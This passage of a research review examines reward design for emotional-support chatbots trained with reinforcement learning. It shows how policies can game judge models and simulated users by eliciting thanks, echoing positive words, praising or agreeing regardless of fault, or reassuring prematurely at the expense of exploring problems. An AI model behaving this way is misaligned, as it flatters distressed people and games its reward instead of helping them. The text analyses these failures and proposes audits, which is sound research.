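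By PPDPP's own measure, reinforcement learning raised its success rate on ESConv from 73.08% to 84.62%, or from 95 to 110 of the 130 test cases, and reduced the average conversation from 5.24 turns to 4.56. ChatGPT with no planner succeeded in 76.92% of cases. Human annotators also compared PPDPP with Ask-an-Expert, which asks another language model for advice at each turn. PPDPP lost on comforting by 27% to 14% but won on suggestions by 52% to 12%. These ratings do not show that PPDPP had simply become more soothing, so the effect of such a reward on the choice of strategy needs its own test.

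### When "somewhat better" counts as success

Later researchers kept the four possible verdicts and used the lenient threshold. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MASP, which trains a support agent and a simulated user against each other so that the user learns to resist. For ESConv, a judge model gives three verdicts after each exchange, and the conversation counts as a success if their scores average at least 0.5.

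One MASP agent, built on the very small language model Qwen3-0.6B, succeeded in all 195 test conversations against the resisting user. The first success was labeled "somewhat better" in 194 conversations and "resolved" in one. Success took 1.65 exchanges on average, which leaves hardly any time to find out what the problem is. The ordinary simulated user took longer to satisfy, at 2.11 exchanges, so the adversarial training did not make this test harder to pass.

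Liu and colleagues report these counts themselves and caution against making too much of the perfect score. On another dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, they required the label "resolved", and the same small model succeeded in only 3.6% of conversations with a resisting user. The stricter requirement probably explains much of the drop, but the conversations and the definition of "resolved" also differed. The success judge's outcomes matched those of human annotators in all 100 conversations compared, but these were about donating to charity. People usually say outright whether they will donate, whereas relief often has to be inferred.

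MASP's training reward is more elaborate than its success test, but it is also inferred from text. A model estimates the simulated user's beliefs, desires, intentions and mood, and the agent earns a reward when these move toward a fixed target. In the target for ESConv, the user believes that talking with the supporter can help and intends to try a concrete suggestion. A user could move partway toward this target just by valuing the agent more, without coping any better.

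The choice of models can change a success rate greatly. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ESCA*, reran PPDPP with Llama models writing the replies and a larger Llama model judging success. They allowed ten turns instead of eight, yet PPDPP succeeded in only 6.15% of conversations with one Llama model and 11.54% with another, compared with 84.62% in the original paper. The models writing the replies, playing the seeker and judging the outcome all changed, so it is unclear which change caused the drop, and success rates from different judges should not be compared directly.

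One of their transcripts shows how much the wording of the question matters. A simulated seeker, whose friends have shamed her for not giving more to charity, says that being acknowledged makes her feel a bit better, but that she still feels inadequate or selfish. The model that labels emotional intensity reasonably leaves her at 5, the maximum. But a judge choosing among PPDPP's four verdicts could also reasonably choose "feels better", which would end the conversation as a success.

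### Judges compared with the people they judge

Deng and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts on simulated conversations against those of human annotators. The F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 93.4 out of 100 with ten samples and 88.2 with one. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports similarly good results on 450 psychotherapy utterances, where a language model's emotion scores agreed with those of trained lay annotators at an average intraclass correlation of 0.743 (1 is perfect agreement). These checks show that a model can replace a human reader, but the human reader also has only the text and may misjudge the seeker in the same way.

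Agreement is much lower when the correct labels come from the person who wrote the text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 US social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked other people and five language models to label the same posts. Agreement with the writer ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human readers, averaging an F1 of 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for readers who matched the writer's age group, gender and race. Relief, the emotion that matters most for this reward, was among the hardest for both people and models to recognize.

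The models in that study date from 2024, and a post gives less context than a conversation, so newer models may judge support dialogue better. But even in conversations, outside annotators' labels can agree only weakly with participants' reports of their own emotions. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the two in customer-service chats and found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

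Two papers test models against the ESConv seekers' own ratings. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a model built from ESConv ratings specifically to predict how distressed a seeker is after the conversation. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.345. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, the model accounts for about 12% of the variation in seekers' ratings.

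*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports even weaker results for a judge model that scored 65 ESConv conversations on eight aspects of quality. Its average score had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the seeker's rating of the supporter's relevance, 0.17 with her rating of empathy, and 0.06 with the fall in her emotional intensity. The judge was rating quality rather than predicting relief, and with only 65 conversations, the true correlation with relief could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.30. ESConv's filter had also removed many of the conversations that went badly, which leaves less variation to detect. Still, a developer who used this score as a reward for reducing distress would have almost no evidence that it tracks distress.

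A reward that correlates only weakly with the true benefit can still be useful. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring of eight replies, and that the judge's scores and the true benefits are normally distributed. With a perfect judge, the chosen reply would be 1.42 standard deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.345 it would be about 0.49 better, and with a correlation of 0.06 about 0.09 better. Random errors slow learning but tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas training will amplify errors that consistently favor the same kind of reply.

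The published correlations also come from comparisons between conversations, while GRPO compares replies to the same message. A judge could get a correlation of 0.345 by detecting which seekers have easier problems, and still be unable to tell which of eight replies would help a particular person. To test this, a developer could sample two replies to each of many messages, have the judge pick the better one, and send the seeker one of the two at random. If the judge ranks replies better than chance, the seekers who received its picks should report more relief on average.

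### Errors that training could exploit

Politeness is the most obvious source of consistent error. People thank a supporter for trying, or because they want to leave. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, a test conversation ends when the simulated seeker ends it or when her emotion score reaches 0.6 in a message that also expresses gratitude. Requiring both is safer than relying on thanks alone, but a warm "thank you so much" could satisfy both. The evaluation excludes conversations that have not ended within 20 turns, so the results can leave out seekers whom the agent never satisfied.

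A developer can check whether the judge is rewarding politeness by deleting the thanks from a seeker's last message and scoring it again. It is if "Thank you, I'll try to sleep" counts as feeling better but "I'll try to sleep" does not. Adding thanks to messages from people who reported no relief shows how easily an agent could raise its score by prompting seekers to thank it.

Sarcasm causes the opposite mistake. "Great, that fixes everything" contains only positive words, and a classifier that scores one message at a time may rate it as positive. A judge model given the whole conversation is more likely to detect the sarcasm. The test set should contain messages that their writers, not their readers, marked as sarcastic. Li and colleagues cite Oprea and Magdy, who found it necessary to distinguish the sarcasm a writer intends from the sarcasm a reader perceives.

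Masking is harder to detect because a seeker who writes "I'm fine now" out of shame, or out of fear that the agent will alert someone, may write exactly what a relieved person would. A better classifier or a second judge can't fix this, so the developer has to compare the judge's scores with ratings that seekers give privately, away from the agent, and look especially at conversations where the judge's score indicates relief but the seeker's rating doesn't. A follow-up rating the next day may catch some of the people who also masked their feelings in the first rating.

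The agent can also prompt the seeker to use positive words. If it asks "Are you feeling a little calmer now?" and she answers "a little calmer, I guess", a judge may take her words as evidence of relief, although the agent supplied them. SUPPORTER's conversation-level reward scores the agent's words directly, so she doesn't even need to repeat them. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) partly avoids this problem when measuring change in simulated help-seekers. A model fills in standard questionnaires on stress and mood after seeing only the help-seeker's first two and last two messages. The agent's cheerful language then cannot influence the score directly, though words the seeker has borrowed from it still can. A developer could also flag emotional words that appeared first in the agent's messages and check whether the score falls when they are removed. The paper warns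 that its scores are inferences and should not be equated with measured human states.

All of these errors vary between groups of people. In the study of social media posts, readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these. Giving the language models the author's demographic details improved their labels only slightly. All the authors were in the United States, and the study didn't separate the effect of dialect from other effects, so it gives little evidence of how a judge would handle another dialect or a culture in which people complain less openly. If a judge misses relief in one group's way of writing, the agent will learn less about what helps that group. If the judge mistakes restraint for relief, training will reward the agent for leaving reserved users alone. An average over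 all users can hide both problems, so the developer should compare the judge's scores with self-ratings separately for each language, dialect and cultural group among its users.

Even a judge that identifies emotion perfectly can give a good conversation a low score. In an evaluation for *DeepSAGE* (2026), a system for cognitive behavioral therapy, evaluators were told that lower emotional intensity doesn't necessarily mean better therapy, because clients may disclose stronger emotions as they come to trust the therapist. A seeker who starts with "work is stressful" and later admits that she has thought about dying will sound much worse. On PPDPP's scale, she might drop from "the same" to "worse" just when the supporter has learned what it most needs to know. Developers can catch this by having clinicians review conversations in which the score falls sharply, and by testing the judge on examples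 where a good question leads to a painful disclosure.

The developer also has to repeat these checks after training. A judge's scores may match the ratings of seekers who talked to human supporters reasonably well, but the trained policy will produce more of whatever the judge overrates, and seekers will respond to it differently than they did to humans. The developer can detect this by collecting new private ratings from people who talked to the trained policy. If the judge's scores have risen much more than the seekers' own ratings, the policy has learned to produce what the judge overrates.

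## Rewarding the emotional state of a simulated user

The language model that plays a simulated user also scores how she feels, so the developer does not have to infer her mood from her messages. The developer first generates a persona with a problem and a hidden need, such as wanting someone to listen. After each of the policy's replies, the model playing her updates her emotion score and writes a next message that fits it. Training rewards the policy for the final score, the changes from turn to turn, or a mixture of the two. PPDPP and MASP also used simulated users, but their rewards came from models that assessed the conversation without playing the user.

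### How RLVER scores a conversation

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned an existing test called SAGE into a training environment. In SAGE, a language model generates a persona from three lines of everyday conversation and a personality trait. It then writes the persona's background, including a timeline of events, the conflicts involved and the solutions the persona has already tried. The background also specifies which kinds of reply will meet the persona's hidden need and raise its score, and which will lower it.

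After each reply from the policy, the simulator writes down what the reply was trying to express, whether this served the character's purpose and hidden need, what she is thinking, and how she feels about the reply. It then raises or lowers her emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. A second prompt uses this analysis to write her next message, which may hint at the hidden need but must not reveal it. At 100 she can thank the policy and say goodbye, and if the score falls very low she leaves. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

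SAGE's instructions define this score by how much the character enjoys the conversation and engages with it, so it isn't quite a measure of distress. She could reach 100 after a pleasant talk that left her problem unchanged. The policy's instructions have a similar slant, describing the seeker as a friend and the goal as to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". A developer worried about dependence would not want the second part, since it makes closeness to the agent an aim in its own right.

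Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" in a weaker sense than the one used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. The simulator derives each change through fixed steps and records its reasons, so a developer can read why a score moved, which is not possible with a learned reward model. But there is no correct score to compare it with. A developer can check that the score follows from the script and still not know whether a person in that situation would feel the same. Wang and colleagues do cite strong correlations between SAGE's scores and two other measures, a standard questionnaire on the quality of helping relationships and ratings of empathy in individual messages. Both measure how good the supporter seems rather than whether the seeker's distress has fallen.

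The 500 training scenarios cover eight hidden needs. In 66 of them the character believes she did nothing wrong and wants the policy to agree, and in 57 she wants praise for what she did. Agreement and praise earn reward in these scenarios whether or not she was at fault. In others she wants the policy to empathize deeply (64) or simply to listen (63). In the remaining half she wants help reflecting on her own part in events (66), a critical analysis of the underlying problem (66), an explanation of why other people acted as they did (60) or practical advice (58). The environment therefore nominally rewards much more than comfort.

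### What the policy learned

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate expected reward. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply, and others answered directly. The researchers then tested each version on 100 new scenarios.

| Model | Mean final score | Conversations that reached 100 | Conversations that ended below 10 |
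|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger commercial model that scored 82.4 on the same test in June 2025. It lost little elsewhere, falling from 77.8 to 76.6 on a set of mathematics problems. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 mainly shows that the policy learned to satisfy this simulator. In casual chat, which the training did not cover, the same version rose from 37.8 to 62.1, but 30% of its conversations still ended below 10.

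Training against a more demanding simulator produced worse policies. Wang and colleagues built a version that revealed less and whose mood improved only if the policy addressed the hidden need. It responded positively to 33.1% of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary simulator. Training with PPO against it produced scores of only 66.4 for the policy that reasoned before replying and 19.8 for the one that replied directly. Even when the demanding simulator was also used for testing, policies trained on the ordinary one scored higher, by 59.6 to 44.7 with reasoning and 47.7 to 25.9 without. Wang and colleagues suspect that a weak model rarely produces a reply that a strict simulated user accepts, and so gets too little feedback to learn from.

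The ordinary simulator is easier to learn from partly because it sometimes accepts general encouragement that does not address the hidden need. This may help explain the change in the policies' style. On a scale from −5 for solution-oriented replies to +5 for empathetic ones, every version began on the solution side, and the two that reasoned before replying reached +4.08 and +3.92. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common. Advice stayed rare, although half of the characters wanted analysis, reflection or advice.

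Wang and colleagues describe this as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and call advice and problem analysis "low-effort shortcuts". Some of the evidence supports them. Early in training, a reply containing advice lowered the simulated user's score by about 4 points on average. By the end, advice from the best version raised the score, so the policy had probably learned when to offer it. The PPO version that replied directly also became the best at crafting solutions, according to a judge model. But "deep empathy" is a generous label for a category that includes self-disclosure that agrees with the seeker's view and stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model doesn't have. Some of the increase in deep empathy could therefore be agreement or invented stories, and the published frequencies don't separate these from the rest.

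### Giving credit to individual replies

RLVER's reward covers the whole conversation, so a good question and a clumsy remark share the same credit. Rewarding each change in emotion could separate them. If $e_t$ is the emotion score after reply $t$ and $e_0$ is the score at the start, the discounted sum of the changes is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate scores cancel and $R$ is just $e_T - e_0$. Two conversations with the same starting score then rank exactly as they would by final score. With a smaller $\gamma$ the order can reverse, as in these two invented conversations:

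| Emotion score after reply | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter comforts first | 40 | 48 | 56 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Supporter asks first | 40 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 47 | 55 | 63 |

A reward for the final score favors asking first, by 63 to 60. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted changes add up to more for comforting first (19.2) than for asking first (18.6), because most of the second seeker's improvement comes late.

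*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards each reply for improving a simulated user's emotional state, with a discount factor of 0.95. The user needs the supporter to understand her thinking, soothe her feelings and make her more able to act. After each reply, a judge model updates a score for each need. The three scores form a point in space, with every need satisfied at the origin, and the reward is how much the reply reduces the straight-line distance to the origin. Rewarding the distance itself worked much worse in one comparison (a score of 18.2 instead of 38.5), because a poor reply late in a good conversation can still leave the user near the origin and so earn a high reward.

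GRPO compares replies to the same message, but simulated conversations diverge after the first turn. MICA therefore makes two other comparisons and weights them equally. The first compares a reply's immediate reward with those of all the replies in the group of conversations. The second compares the discounted sum of rewards from that reply onward with the sums at the same turn number in the other conversations. On EMPA, the test that supplied the simulator, MICA raised the score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 15.7 to 58.2. GRPO, using one total reward for each conversation, raised it to 28.2.

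When Zhang and colleagues put more weight on later rewards, the average conversation grew from 26.9 turns to 32.3. They welcome this because good support often takes time. PPDPP instead favors shorter conversations by penalizing each turn that leaves the conversation unfinished. Neither incentive depends on whether a conversation needs more time or the agent is merely prolonging it.

One of their sample conversations suggests what the judge model rewards. A simulated user has finally learned to parallel park, then recalls several humiliations, including a driving instructor's insult and a failed driving test. The policy praises her growth in every turn and never asks a real question. The judge gives it one point on each need in 11 of the 12 turns, and more in the other. Praise may suit someone who is celebrating, but a score that hardly varies does little to show which replies helped, and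 a policy could earn it by affirming whatever the user says.

### Slower moods and predicted futures

A simulator can reduce the reward for quick comfort by changing its mood slowly. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the user's negative emotion (mostly anger, in scenes of conflict) and trust in the model, both from 0 to 100. Each score can move by at most 8 points a turn, and the simulator is instructed not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. Conversations run for up to eight turns, so a single warm reply cannot earn most of the reward. The final reward is the average of the two scores' progress toward a realistic good outcome for the scenario. For example, when a user pressures the model to give up a necessary boundary, a good outcome is that she is less frustrated and still willing to talk after the model refuses. All 15 models tested left the user worse off in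 these scenes.

Training with the final reward alone raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score across all scenes from −22.4 to −4.9. Adding credit for the change at each turn raised it to +22.4. To calculate these credits, Zhu and colleagues subtract the conversation's average change from each turn's change, so the credits sum to zero. The credits therefore shift reward between replies without changing the conversation's total. Without this subtraction, the score reached only +10.0.

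The method can still penalize a useful opening question. Suppose both of EIBench's scores improve by the amounts in the table above, 50 points of improvement count as full success, and the group contains only these two conversations. Under Zhu and colleagues' settings, the comforting first reply gets an advantage of 0.40 and the first question gets about −0.58, although the conversation that began with the question ended better. The credit goes to the later replies in that conversation instead.

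Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict the benefit of such a question before it appears. Their system, RLFF-ESC, samples several replies to a message and simulates how the conversation would continue after each one. A critic model scores the continuation at every turn until it judges the problem solved or the turns run out. The value of the original reply is then

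$$\frac{\text{critic's final score} + 1/\text{number of turns}}{2}$$

Yang and colleagues convert these values into labels of 1 or 0 and train a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation so far. GRPO can then score single replies by their expected consequences. However, the formula also rewards speed. A critic's score of 0.8 after two turns gives 0.65, while a perfect 1.0 after ten turns gives 0.55. A threshold between those values would label the quicker, less complete resolution a success and the slower one a failure. The simulated futures come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so if that model asks a good question but cannot make good use of the answer, the reward model will learn to give such questions low scores.

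In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulate only the user's next message. Their method, RAPO, first uses GPT-4o to pick out the turns in recorded conversations where the supporter's reply really affected the seeker, which removes many routine expressions of sympathy. The policy writes several replies for each of these turns, and a simulator writes the user's reaction to each reply. A reward model compares all the replies and reactions, ranks the replies and writes a critique of each. GRPO uses the ranking to train the policy. For the worst reply, RAPO also measures how seeing the critique and the user's reaction changes the policy's word choices, then trains the policy to make those changed choices without seeing either.

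The critique can show why a reply ranked low, which is useful because advice that came too early and a remark that dismissed the seeker's feelings might get equally bad scores but need different corrections. But a single reaction may come too early to show the value of a good question, unless the reward model takes the question's purpose into account.

### The whole path, and private thoughts

A final score doesn't show how the user got there. ETrajEval, an evaluation framework for support models, describes the whole emotional trajectory by its level, volatility and centroid. The simplest measure of level would be the average emotion score, which in the table above is 57.3 for comforting first and 47.0 for asking first. Volatility would distinguish steady improvement from swings between relief and despair, even if both ended at 60. A centroid is the average position of all the points on a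 path, so it can summarize states with more than one dimension, such as EIBench's combination of emotion and trust. These measures can reveal that a user was miserable until the last message. But if they were used as rewards, a policy could raise the average level by steering the user away from anything painful.

EmoHarbor, another benchmark, separates the simulated user's private thoughts from her messages. This separation addresses one of the main weaknesses of judging relief from messages alone, because she can write a polite thank-you while thinking that the supporter missed the point. RLVER's simulator also writes private thoughts before it answers, though in both cases a language model invents the thoughts.

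EmoHarbor also scores problem resolution and mood improvement separately, each from 1 to 5. In Ye and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, RAPO raised problem resolution from 2.03 to 2.46 but mood improvement only from 2.00 to 2.05. The overall score rose slightly, from 2.99 to 3.04. Imitating the supporters in ESConv had a much larger effect, lowering the overall score to 1.66.

### The simulator's theory of comfort

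In all of these systems, the policy learns to satisfy the simulator's assumptions about what comforts people. If the script has the user cheer up when someone agrees that she was blameless, the policy learns to agree. EIBench offers some evidence of how much the choice of simulator matters. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests with Qwen3-Max and then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user, and each model scored itself unusually high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Without the self-scored models, the two rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.93).

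The policy that Zhu and colleagues trained against Qwen3-Max scored +22.4 with that simulator and +16.6 with the other simulator. The drop was largest where the model had to comfort the user or build rapport, which suggests that the two simulators differ most in what they score as warmth. On SAGE, the same policy scored 28.7, up from 16.3 before training. RLVER gained much more by training inside SAGE, though the two started from different base models and only about a quarter of EIBench's training scenarios involved support.

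Replacing the judge is a useful check, but it cannot show that the judge's scores are correct. Zhang and colleagues trained MICA with three different judge models and got very similar results, and the judges largely agreed about which needs each reply had met. The judges may all be right, or they may share the same errors about what comforts people. Comparing model judgments with human ones gives better evidence. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 judgments from annotators who talked to pairs of models in EIBench's scenarios and chose the better one. The annotators' ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. However, the annotators were playing roles, and they gave more credit than the simulators did to phrases that put the model and the user on the same side, such as "let's figure this out together". RLVER, MICA and EIBench do not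 test their trained policies on people in real distress, so their results don't show whether the gains would transfer.

Every reward here also stops at or before the end of the conversation:

| System | What earns the reward | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| RLVER | Emotion score at the end | 8 or 10 turns (the paper gives both figures) |
| RLFF-ESC | Predicted success of a simulated continuation | Until the problem seems solved or the turns run out |
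| MICA | Progress toward satisfied needs at each turn | Up to 15 or 30 turns, depending on the model |
| RAPO | Rank among replies to the same message | The user's next message |
| EIBench | Final emotion and trust, with credit for each turn | Up to 8 turns |

Yang and colleagues use "enduring" emotional impact to mean a reply's effect on later turns of the same conversation. The simulation ends when the user leaves, so even if her score is 100, it can't show whether she might feel worse the next morning or ignore a friend's call to talk to the agent again. A developer could add a second conversation, set a week later, with a simulator that also tracks her sleep, friendships and use of the agent. But the simulator would then have to be built on a theory of how dependence develops as well as one of what comforts people, and the policy would be trained against both.

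## Checking what the reward does to validation, questions and problem-solving

A developer can't tell from a rising reward whether the policy has become a better listener or only a more soothing one, so they have to look at the replies. The simplest check is an audit of support strategies. The developer runs the models from before and after training on the same openings from seekers, labels the strategy of every supporter message, and compares how often each model asks questions, reassures and makes suggestions.

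### Auditing the mix of strategies

The "before" model should be the one that reinforcement learning started from. If the developer first trained it to imitate human supporters, auditors should use the model from after that step. Otherwise they will mistake habits learned from imitation for effects of the reward.

ESConv's eight strategy labels are a reasonable start, but "affirmation and reassurance" is too broad because it covers both praise for something the seeker did and a promise that things will get better. An audit needs separate labels for validating a feeling, praising an action, promising improvement, and agreeing with a claim or plan. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models as supporters, already separates emotional validation from offering hope. Its language-model classifier matched human labels closely enough to compare totals, so people may only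 need to check a sample. The people checking should not know which version of the model wrote each message.

A message can also need more than one label. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of messages combining several strategies rose from 7.05% to 12.50% over 16 steps of reinforcement learning. If an auditor had to pick one label per message, a message that reassures and then asks a question might be counted only as reassurance. The model could then seem to ask fewer questions when it was only combining them with reassurance more often.

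The audit should then plot the shares by stage of the conversation, because a question at the end does less good than one at the start. Inferring the stage from the strategies themselves would be circular: a policy that never explores would have no exploration stage to examine. It is safer to use position. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, divide each conversation into six parts. For message $k$ of $N$, a slightly corrected version of their formula is

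$$\text{stage} = \left\lfloor \frac{6\,(k-1)}{N} \right\rfloor + 1$$

(Their version uses $k$ instead of $k-1$, which puts the last message in a seventh part.)

The most useful single measure is the share of conversations in which the supporter reassures or suggests something before asking an exploratory question, including those where the supporter never asks one. "How can I help you today?" and "Are you feeling a little calmer now?" aren't exploratory, because neither asks about the problem or the risk. Some seekers explain everything in their first message, and then it may be right to comfort them at once. Clinicians should therefore mark in advance which openings call for a question, such as the one from the seeker who no longer sees the point.

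No particular share of reassurance is correct. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that reassurance makes up 16.60% of ESConv and 26.47% of ServeForEmo, another support dataset. Suggestions are also more common in ServeForEmo (21.19%, compared with 14.69% in ESConv). The developer should therefore compare the same model on the same openings before and after training with the reward. To judge whether a change is larger than chance would produce, the developer should resample whole conversations, since messages within one conversation are not independent.

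### How a reward for relief can suppress the better reply

Suppose a seeker starts with a distress rating of 4. These numbers are invented:

| Reply | Start | End of conversation | A week later | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures her | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Works on the problem | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the policy writes two replies of each kind, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives each reassuring reply an advantage of +1 and each reply that works on the problem an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes the reassuring replies more likely, even though, a week after receiving one, the seeker's distress rating was back where it started. A reward based on the rating a week later would be 0 for the reassuring replies and 2 for those that work on the problem, which would reverse the advantages.

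The penalty on each problem-solving reply grows as such replies become rarer. If a share $p$ of the group reassures and the rest work on the problem, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{reassure}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{problem}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If three of four replies are reassuring, each reassuring reply has an advantage of about 0.58 and the other has −1.73. With seven of eight, the advantages are about 0.38 and −2.65. Once all the replies reassure equally well, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero, so nothing in the reward leads the policy back to working on the problem. The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows the shift toward reassurance but doesn't change its direction.

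In this example, the seeker's rating at the end of the conversation is honest, because she does feel better. The reward goes wrong only because it leaves out what happens afterward. Such a reward need not go wrong, since some people feel relieved as soon as somebody asks the right question. The audit has to find out whether a given reward has this problem.

### Language models already favored reassurance

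Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, asked language models to choose a strategy and write the next supporter message at 4,833 points in ESConv conversations. Nobody had trained these models to reduce distress. The versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT date from 2023, so the results are now history, but they show where a policy can start:

| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA2-70B |
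|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| The other four together | 37.4% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 26.2% |

LLaMA2-70B had two examples in its prompt and the other two models had none, which may partly explain its better balance. In sample replies from the exploration stage, Kang and colleagues found that most models expressed empathy before they had explored enough. Psychologists who reviewed the replies also thought ChatGPT overused affirmation.

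Later papers have adopted the measure of preference bias that Kang and colleagues proposed. It treats each choice as a contest between the strategy the model picked and the one the human supporter used. From these contests it estimates a strength $p_i$ for each of the eight strategies, scaled so that the average is 1. The bias is the standard deviation of the strengths:

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(p_i - 1)^2}$$

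GPT-4's strength was 4.26 for reassurance and 0.11 for questions. A model would score 0 if all strategies had equal strength, and the maximum of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ if one strategy had all the strength.

Lower bias often went with better replies, but not always. Human annotators gave 16.7% of ChatGPT's replies a failing score for the seeker's likely satisfaction. When a separately trained planner chose the strategy, bias fell from 1.38 to 0.36 and failures fell to 8.0%. When ChatGPT criticized and rewrote its own replies, bias rose to 1.53 and failures rose slightly, to 17.4%, but annotators preferred the rewritten replies to the originals by 50.5% to 24.5%. The measure treats the crowdworker's choice as correct, so a model's bias score can rise when it asks a good question where the crowdworker offered reassurance.

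### What researchers have measured after training

The closest test of whether rewards for relief narrow the mix comes from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*. They trained PPDPP, the planner whose judge asks whether the patient feels better, with three different language models. They then compared its choices with those of the same language models choosing a strategy from a prompt alone. Besides bias, they measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its choices over more strategies. On emotional support they found:

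| Language model | Bias, prompt alone | Bias, PPDPP | Entropy, prompt alone | Entropy, PPDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 1.54 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 2.13 | 1.62 |

Huang and colleagues don't give the unit of entropy. If it is bits, LLaMA3-70B's variety fell from the equivalent of about 3.6 equally common strategies to about 1.7. With all three models, TRIP, another trained planner, was also more biased than prompting. GDPZero and DPDP, two planners that search through possible continuations, were less biased on this task. With GPT-4.1, GDPZero had lower bias but less than half the entropy (0.61 instead of 1.32), so an audit should report both bias and entropy.

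This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because PPDPP's planner first learns by imitating human supporters, and imitation can also narrow a model's choices. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, imitation raised the bias of a LLaMA model from 1.18 to 2.65, the maximum. The model still used several strategies, since its average F1 score across the eight was 30.28, and a model that used only one could score at most 12.5. To isolate the reward, Huang and colleagues would have had to compare the planner after imitation with the same planner after reinforcement learning.

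They did vary which language model played each part. Changing the seeker's model had the largest effect: the resulting strategy mixes had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 means identical. Changing the judge's model gave a similarity of about 0.8. Giving the simulated seekers varied personalities didn't help, as average bias on emotional support rose in all 12 combinations of planner and language model, though the overall differences weren't statistically significant.

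In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added four strategies that a good supporter should avoid: minimizing the problem, interrupting, confronting and directing. Over ten rounds of training with GPT-4.1, two planners chose these strategies more and more often. Directing and minimizing tended to go with higher success rates, because the judge counted a conversation as a success if the seeker felt better or the issue was resolved. Minimizing is close to premature reassurance, but directing is nearly the opposite of validation. A reward for quick relief can therefore favor telling people what to do as well as reassuring them too soon.

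The experiment shows that such a reward can change a planner's choices during training. It doesn't show that an ordinary agent would start minimizing, since Huang and colleagues supplied the bad options and wrote special prompts to get the models to carry them out. They also don't report how often the planner chose each ordinary strategy, so their results don't show whether it asked questions less often.

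Of the eight trained systems described above that reward relief or signs of it (SUPPORTER, PPDPP, MASP, RLVER, MICA, RLFF-ESC, RAPO and EIBench's policy), only RLVER appears to have published figures on how often it used each tactic over the course of training. RLVER uses its own categories, though, and doesn't break the figures down by stage of the conversation. For the other seven, there is no basis for saying that the reward increased validation or reduced questions.

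Comparing the models only after training can't fill this gap. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* finds that MICA mostly paraphrases, whatever the seeker's emotion, while RLVER relies on advice, validation and offers of assistance. Without the same figures for the base models, we can't tell whether training produced these patterns or left them unchanged. The finding about advice also seems to conflict with RLVER's own analysis, in which advice stayed rare. The two analyses used different labels and scenarios, which is a good reason to settle on both before starting an audit.

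### Rewarding the quality of replies instead

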